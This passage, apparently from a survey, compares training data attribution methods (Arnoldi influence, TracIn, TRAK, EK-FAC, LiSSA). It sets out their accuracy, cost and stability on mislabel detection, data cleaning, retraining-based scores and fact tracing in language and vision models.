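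The researchers also used a smaller network, with about 3,000 parameters, for which they could compute the exact Hessian. With enough directions, Arnoldi influence found wrong labels better than the exact influence function did, which they attribute to eigenvalues close to zero in the exact Hessian. Truncation can evidently help with data cleaning, but a high score on this test is therefore no evidence that a method closely matches the influence function.

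Arnoldi influence performed best on translation. Schioppa and colleagues trained a German–English model on WMT17, a clean collection of 6 million sentence pairs, then took samples of 4,096 pairs and shuffled 256 of the translations in each. With 20 directions, average precision in finding the shuffled pairs was 54.4 for Arnoldi influence and 28.0 for random projection. Using only the last three layers of the decoder, which produces the translation, cut the Arnoldi figure to 28.5. Schioppa (2024), in *Efficient Sketches for Training Data Attribution and Studying the Loss Landscape*, also found that scores from selected layers are inaccurate and advised against using them.

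They also cleaned Paracrawl, a collection of 100 million sentence pairs from the web that contains many wrong languages, partial translations and fragments. They kept the pairs with the lowest self-influence and trained a new model on them. Its quality was measured in BLEU, which counts overlaps with human translations on a scale up to 100:

| Training data | BLEU |
|---|---|
| All of Paracrawl | 17.8 |
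| Simple filtering rules (14% kept) | 22.6 |
| Random projection, cleanest 10% | 28.6 |
| Arnoldi, cleanest 10% | 30.8 |
| Arnoldi, cleanest 1% | 19.6 |

This is stronger evidence than finding planted errors, because the noise was real and the researchers retrained the model. But most of the gain did not depend on the Hessian, since random projection gave 10.8 of the 13 points that Arnoldi influence gained over the unfiltered data. Keeping only 1% of the data worked badly, probably because the pairs with the lowest self-influence were short and simple, such as "Statistik Schweiz" and "Statistics Switzerland".

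Schioppa and colleagues fine-tuned a Vision Transformer with 300 million parameters on CIFAR-10, a dataset of photographs, and mislabelled 10% of the test images. With all the layers and 20 directions, average precision was 57.4 for Arnoldi influence and 59.2 for random projection. Arnoldi influence had the highest score, 64.4 with the top tenth of the parameters and 10 directions, but random projection scored higher in four of the six settings. They suggest that curvature may be unnecessary for this model and task.

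They ran TracIn only on MNIST, because they considered it too slow for the larger models. In their summary, they describe Arnoldi influence as ten times faster than TracIn with "better or similar accuracy", but TracIn was more accurate in the MNIST test above. Bejan, Sokolov and Filippova (2023), in *Make Every Example Count*, later compared the two on Natural Questions, a set of Google queries with answers from Wikipedia. After they removed the 10% of examples with the highest self-influence, the retrained model answered 58.5% of questions exactly right with Arnoldi scores and 58.1% with TracIn scores from three checkpoints. A model trained on all the examples answered 59.1% exactly right.

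### Time and memory

The scoring times above leave out the 353 seconds that the Arnoldi iteration took on MNIST. Scoring the data once would take about 355 seconds in total for Arnoldi influence with 100 directions, and 42 seconds for TracIn with ten checkpoints. Each further pass takes 1.9 seconds instead of 42, so Arnoldi influence takes less total time after about nine passes. Engineers who store compressed TracIn gradients can also avoid repeating much of that method's work, so Arnoldi influence would need more passes to become faster overall.

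The reported scoring speed-up over LiSSA, three to four orders of magnitude, excludes the time spent on the Arnoldi iteration. With that time included, the first pass on MNIST was about 14 times as fast as LiSSA, and the advantage grows with every later pass.

The iteration took 139 minutes for the translation model and 15 hours for the Vision Transformer, which ran on a single four-core TPU, one of Google's machine-learning chips. Scoring Paracrawl at the reported 2.2 million pairs an hour would take about 45 hours on a 16-core TPU. For a data set of that size, the iteration, which is done only once, takes a small part of the total time.

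Memory is a harder limit. Step 3 compares each new vector with all the earlier ones, so the computer has to hold about 200 vectors, each with as many numbers as the model has parameters. At four bytes per number, these would take 240 GB for a model with 300 million parameters and 6.4 TB for one with 8 billion. Schioppa and colleagues moved the vectors from the TPU to the host computer's main memory after each iteration. After the last iteration, the computer only needs to keep the chosen directions. Ten of them would take 12 GB for the smaller model and 320 GB for the larger.

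Regardless of speed, Arnoldi influence has one practical advantage over TracIn because it needs only the model's final parameters. People who download a published model often have nothing else, as Wei, Padhi and colleagues point out in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (2024).

### How stable the scores are

If self-influence reveals something about the data, training the same model again should give a similar ranking. Bejan and colleagues trained models twice, with different batch sizes, data orders and starting parameters, and compared the Arnoldi rankings. For Natural Questions, the rank correlation was between 0.78 and 0.93, depending on the layers used, and the two runs shared 78% to 88% of the top tenth. For Paracrawl, the correlation was between 0.73 and 0.77, and the runs shared only 41% to 51% of the top tenth. TracIn's rankings had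 higher correlations in every case where the researchers tested both methods.

Changing the model made a larger difference. The correlation was 0.43 to 0.63 between versions with 220 million and 770 million parameters, and 0.29 to 0.59 between two designs of the same size. A list of suspicious examples from one model is therefore a poor predictor of which examples will be hard for another.

The settings of the Arnoldi iteration hardly affected the scores. Using 100 directions instead of 30, or a different random starting vector, gave scores that had a correlation of 0.99 with the original scores. This shows the procedure is repeatable, but not that its scores are close to those of the full influence function. Both versions keep only the steepest of 220 million directions, so they leave out nearly all the same terms.

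These figures also cover only self-influence. Explaining a prediction requires scores between different examples. For those, Bejan and colleagues cite earlier work that used other methods of computing influence, in which the rank correlation between training runs was below 0.07.

Even when rankings were stable, real mistakes did not always rank high. When Bejan and colleagues shuffled the labels of 10% of Natural Questions, 94% of the corrupted examples landed in the top 30% by self-influence. But among 205 examples that human experts had checked, none of those with naturally wrong labels were in the top 20%, and most were in the middle or lower part of the ranking. Filtering Paracrawl still raised BLEU from 21.4 to 30.5, on a different test set from the one Schioppa and colleagues used. Self-influence seems more useful for removing large amounts of obvious noise than for finding the occasional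 plausible mistake in a fairly clean data set.

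## Checking the scores against retraining and more exact calculations

Searches for wrong labels use only self-influence, so a method can do well in them without being able to predict how a model would change if some of its training data were removed. *dattri* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports both kinds of test. On neural networks, Arnoldi influence found wrong labels better than chance but predicted the outputs of retrained models no better than chance. Gradient cosines at a single checkpoint had some success predicting those outputs but could not find wrong labels.

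### The linear datamodeling score

Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, proposed a test based on retraining, the linear datamodeling score (LDS). For one test example, it works as follows:

1. Draw random subsets of the training data, for example with half of the examples in each.
2. Train a model on each subset and record its output for the test example.
3. Add up the attribution scores of the training examples in each subset. The sum is the method's prediction for that subset.
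4. Rank the subsets by output and by prediction, and compute the correlation between the two rankings.

The LDS is the average of these correlations over many test examples. Suppose a method gives four training examples, A to D, the scores 5, 2, 1 and −3, and the output is higher when the model is more confident in the correct label:

| Subset | Sum of scores | Predicted rank | Output after retraining | Actual rank |
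|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 7 | 1 | 2.1 | 1 |
| B, C | 3 | 2 | 0.9 | 3 |
| A, D | 2 | 3 | 1.6 | 2 |
| C, D | −2 | 4 | 0.4 | 4 |

Two of the four subsets are each ranked one place off, so the rank correlation is 1 − 6 × (1² + 1²) / (4 × (4² − 1)) = 0.8. A method whose scores were unrelated to the outputs would average about 0.

Using random subsets also addresses the objection about duplicates, because about a quarter of half-size subsets contain neither copy of a duplicated example. The test can therefore detect an effect that deleting only one copy would miss.

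The test needs a lot of computation. Park and colleagues used 100 subsets per data set and trained five models on each, because a single run was too noisy. Even good methods score far below 1. Summing the scores assumes that the effects of different examples add up, which is only roughly true, and some training noise remains after averaging.

### TracIn and Arnoldi influence on this test

Park and colleagues measured the LDS on CIFAR-10 (a set of small photographs), on only the cat and dog photographs from CIFAR-10, on ImageNet, and on QNLI, a task where a language model decides whether a sentence answers a question.

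| Data set | TracIn | Influence function (LiSSA) | TRAK | Datamodels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | 0.056 | – | 0.203 | 0.162 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.056 | 0.037 | 0.271 | 0.199 |
| QNLI | 0.077 | 0.114 | 0.416 | 0.344 |
| ImageNet | 0.008 | 0.037 | 0.188 | 0.145 |

Datamodels are linear regressions that predict a model's output from which examples were in its training subset. Here they were fitted directly to between 1,000 and 30,000 retrained models. TRAK, the researchers' own method, used between 5 and 100 models. TracIn's score on ImageNet is barely distinguishable from zero (the error is ±0.006).

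They also ran Arnoldi influence, using Schioppa and colleagues' original code, and found its scores "not very predictive". A version of TRAK using only one model scored 0.096 on cats and dogs, higher than any of the earlier gradient-based methods they tried.

Park and colleagues gave TracIn an advantage by averaging its scores over as many as 100 separate training runs, which the original method does not do. They used checkpoints from different epochs and found that adding more made little difference. But they compressed TracIn's gradients to between 500 and 1,000 numbers, while TRAK's had between 4,000 and 20,000 in the same experiments. Compression to 1,000 numbers typically shifts the cosine between two gradients by about 0.03, which could hide weak relationships between examples. They computed the LiSSA scores from the last layer alone because LiSSA diverged or ran out of memory with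 more layers.

TRAK also had an advantage because the researchers tested it mainly on the cats and dogs while designing it. On CIFAR-10, they tuned one of its settings to maximise the LDS, though only on the models TRAK had already used. These choices probably widened the gap but are unlikely to explain all of a fivefold difference on CIFAR-10. Deng and colleagues, who had no method of their own in the comparison, got a similar result. On an image classifier, a music generator and a small language model, only TRAK scored clearly above zero, and only when it combined several models.

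TRAK is closer to an influence function than its results suggest. It treats the network as a linear model whose inputs are gradients. For a single model, its score is

φ(z′)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φ(z) (1 − p)

where φ(z) is the randomly projected gradient of the model's output on z, Φ stacks these projections for the whole training set, and p is the probability that the model gives to the correct label of z. The matrix in the middle does the job of the Hessian. With gradients of 4,000 numbers it has 16 million entries, so a computer can invert it directly. TRAK then averages over models trained on different random subsets.

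TRAK and Arnoldi influence both work in a small subspace, but Arnoldi influence keeps only the steepest directions, while each of TRAK's random directions mixes steep and flat ones. Averaging across models also matters, since going from one model to five raised TRAK's score on cats and dogs from 0.096 to 0.203. But averaging can't be the whole explanation, because TracIn used 100 models on the same data.

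Park and colleagues also compared the scores with those of datamodels fitted to as many as 300,000 CIFAR-10 networks. They looked only at training images to which the datamodel gave some weight, meaning those that seemed to matter for the prediction. The rank correlation was 0.26 for TRAK with 100 models, 0.03 for the influence function and 0.00 for TracIn, so TracIn ranked these images no better than a random order would.

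The assumptions behind influence functions hold for a linear classifier, so testing one separates the effect of Arnoldi truncation from the other problems. Deng and colleagues tested a linear classifier with 7,840 parameters on handwritten digits. Influence functions predicted the results of retraining better than most other methods when computed exactly, with LiSSA, or with conjugate gradient (another iterative procedure for the inverse Hessian). Arnoldi influence beat chance but did clearly worse than these three. All four methods use the same formula and differ only in how they calculate the inverse Hessian, so Arnoldi's lower accuracy must come from its approximation or its settings.

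### Removing the top-ranked examples

The LDS depends on the scores of all the training examples, but someone who wants to explain a prediction mostly looks at the top few. Park and colleagues therefore tested the highest-scoring examples using CLIP, a type of network that learns to match images with captions. For each of 100 image–caption pairs, they removed the 400 training examples with the highest scores, less than 0.5% of the data, and retrained the network ten times. They then measured how much the network's measure of similarity between the image and its caption fell.

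Removing the examples selected by TRAK lowered the similarity by 0.36, on a scale where 1 is the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles of similarity in the data set. Removing the examples whose CLIP representations were most similar to the pair's lowered it by 0.11. Removing the examples selected by TracIn had no significant effect.

This is stronger evidence against TracIn than a low LDS, because it concerns the examples a user would look at. It may not hold for every model, though. Yeh and colleagues lowered the outputs of small text classifiers by removing TracIn's top proponents, although the effect was weak when they used only the last layer.

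### Tracing facts in language models

For a language model, "the data behind an answer" can mean the text that states the fact or the text that taught the model to give the answer. A benchmark by Akyürek and colleagues (2022) uses the first meaning. They fine-tuned a model on short encyclopedia texts, each labelled with the facts it expresses, and kept the questions that the model could answer only after this training. For each question, an attribution method should rank the texts that state the fact near the top. Its score, the mean reciprocal rank, is 1 divided by the rank of the first correct text, averaged over the questions. A method that always ranked the first correct text second would score 0.5.

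Akyürek and colleagues found that TracIn did worse than BM25, a standard search formula that does not use the model. BM25 counts the words a text shares with the question and gives rare words more weight. Park and colleagues repeated the test on mT5, a language model with 300 million parameters, and got 0.09 for TracIn, 0.42 for TRAK and 0.77 for BM25.

They then checked whether the labelled texts had caused the answers. For 50 questions that the model answered correctly, they removed different sets of texts and fine-tuned the model again. Accuracy fell by 34% without the texts TRAK selected, by 10% without those BM25 selected, and by only 12% without the texts labelled as sources. A model can evidently learn a fact without a text that states it. It may combine two other facts or pick up a pattern, such as how the name for a country's people follows from the country's name. Some labels may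 also be wrong.

The benchmark therefore tests search more than attribution, and TracIn's score of 0.09 does not prove that it misses the texts that caused an answer. Park and colleagues did not include TracIn in the removal test, so whether it misses those texts for this model is still unknown. For someone who only wants a text that supports an answer, BM25 works better and takes less compute.

### Checking against the influence formula

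A low LDS can mean that the influence function predicts the results of retraining poorly, or that a method approximates the influence function poorly. In *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured only the error in the approximations. They trained a language model with about 1.6 million parameters and computed reference scores with conjugate gradient, using a damped Gauss-Newton matrix in place of the Hessian. For each of ten test passages, they compared every method's ranking of 500 training passages with the reference ranking.

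| Method | Rank correlation | Preparation, once | Time per test passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.612 | 1.2 hours | 3.6 seconds |
| LiSSA | 0.518 | none | 1.3 hours |
| Gradient dot product | 0.219 | none | 5.8 seconds |
| Arnoldi, 20 directions | 0.071 | 3.4 hours | 235 seconds |
| TRAK, 10 models | 0.013 | 18.6 hours | 0.05 seconds |

Arnoldi influence came closer to the reference than TRAK did, but not as close as the plain dot product, which ignores curvature. The two-direction example in the previous section shows how this can happen. Correcting for curvature in 20 directions gains less than the method loses by discarding the other 1.6 million or so.

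Bao and colleagues wrote their own version of the Arnoldi method, and its running time probably overstates how long the method takes. Schioppa and colleagues scored a tenth of MNIST in only 0.2 seconds using ten directions. Using more directions might also have raised the correlation.

The reference scores are approximate because Bao and colleagues ran conjugate gradient on small batches to save computation. LiSSA solves the same equation, so its scores should closely match the reference if both methods have converged, but the correlation was only 0.518. Some of the disagreement in every row is probably due to noise in the reference.

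TRAK did best in Park and colleagues' test and worst in this one, probably because the reference describes one trained model, while TRAK averages over ten others, each trained on half the data. The LDS is more useful for learning what a training procedure would produce from different data, while Bao and colleagues' reference is more relevant to studying one finished model. Each group also promotes the method that won its test, since Park and colleagues invented TRAK and Bao and colleagues built their own method on EK-FAC. Neither of the two Google methods did well in either test.

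### What EK-FAC does differently

EK-FAC keeps every direction in a layer's parameter space and estimates the curvature along each one approximately. It starts from the structure that TracIn uses in the last layer, where a layer's gradient is the product of its input x and the gradient g with respect to its output. The procedure for each layer is:

1. Run training examples through the model, and compute g for labels drawn from the model's own predictions.
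2. Average the products of pairs of entries of x in one matrix, and do the same for g in another.
3. Find the eigenvectors of both matrices. Each pairing of an eigenvector for x with one for g gives a direction in the layer's parameter space.
4. Estimate the curvature along each direction as the average squared component of the gradient in that direction.

To score a pair of examples, the method multiplies their gradients' components along each direction, divides each product by the curvature in that direction plus a damping constant, and adds up the results.

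A layer with 2,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has 2 million parameters, so its full curvature matrix would have 4 trillion entries. The two small matrices have 5 million entries in total, and pairing their eigenvectors gives 2,000 × 1,000 directions, one for every parameter. Storing the eigenvectors and curvatures takes 3.5 times as much memory as the layer, while Arnoldi iteration must store about 200 vectors, each as large as the model.

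EK-FAC is less accurate in each direction because it chooses its directions as if x and g varied independently and ignores curvature that links parameters in different layers. Arnoldi iteration makes neither simplification for the few directions it keeps.

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) applied EK-FAC to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. They computed influence only for the fully connected layers, which hold most of a language model's parameters. The largest model in earlier work on influence functions was Schioppa and colleagues' Vision Transformer, which had 300 million parameters.

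One test compared the scores with the effect of a smaller change than retraining. The finished model adjusts to lower its loss on one added example, while penalties keep its parameters and its other outputs close to their old values. On small networks and on a language model with 810 million parameters, both EK-FAC and LiSSA matched the result better than the gradient dot product did. EK-FAC was about as accurate as LiSSA and much faster when there were several test examples. The texts that EK-FAC ranked highest shared words with the test text, while those that the dot product ranked highest had no noticeable connection to it.

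Grosse and colleagues considered retraining too expensive, so they did not compare their scores with it. They also acknowledge that their test does not show how well this gentler change reflects real training. EK-FAC's success here is evidence about small adjustments to a finished model, as with the influence functions that Koh and Liang checked by continuing training.

They did not test Arnoldi influence or reduce the curvature matrix itself to a few directions. They did compress each test gradient to a matrix of rank 32 per layer, and the scores hardly changed. This is not evidence for Arnoldi influence, because they compressed the gradient after multiplying it by the inverse curvature matrix, when the flat directions already had their large weights.

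The compression addressed a different problem, which TracIn and Arnoldi influence share. Searching all of a language model's pretraining data requires computing a gradient for every text, which takes about as much computation as the pretraining did. Compressing the test gradients let Grosse and colleagues keep hundreds in memory and compare each training gradient with all of them at once. Their alternative was to search only the 10,000 texts that shared the most distinctive words with the test text. This takes less computation, but it misses cases where the model learned from text with different wording.

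### Whether better curvature gives better scores

In a fact-tracing test, Bao and colleagues traced the answers of a fine-tuned 560-million-parameter language model to texts like those in its pretraining data. With little damping, their EK-FAC method ranked the correct texts higher than both BM25 and the gradient dot product did, but damping of 10⁻⁴ removed most of its advantage over the dot product. This follows from the formula, because a damping constant much larger than the curvatures divides every component by nearly the same number, so the curvatures barely affect the scores. Wang and colleagues also report that more accurate products with the inverse Hessian improve attribution.

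More exact calculations do not always give better scores, though. In Deng and colleagues' tests on neural networks, influence functions with an explicitly computed inverse Hessian did no better than chance on the LDS, while LiSSA and conjugate gradient did somewhat better. Schioppa and colleagues had earlier found that Arnoldi influence beat the exact version at finding wrong labels. Eigenvalues that are negative or close to zero probably explain both results. The better results came mostly from methods that keep information from the flat directions but limit the weight of each one.

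Even a good estimate of the curvature does not make the scores reliable for single examples. Deng and colleagues tested methods including TRAK on a small network trained on images of digits, and none could predict the effect of leaving out one training image. They attribute this partly to the test, because leave-one-out effects are less informative for neural networks.

Newer software reflects these results. *dattri-LLM*, a 2026 library for large language models, lists TracIn and EK-FAC among its ready-made methods, but not Arnoldi influence. It also cites TrackStar, a later Google method that uses gradients to trace a language model's output to its pretraining data.
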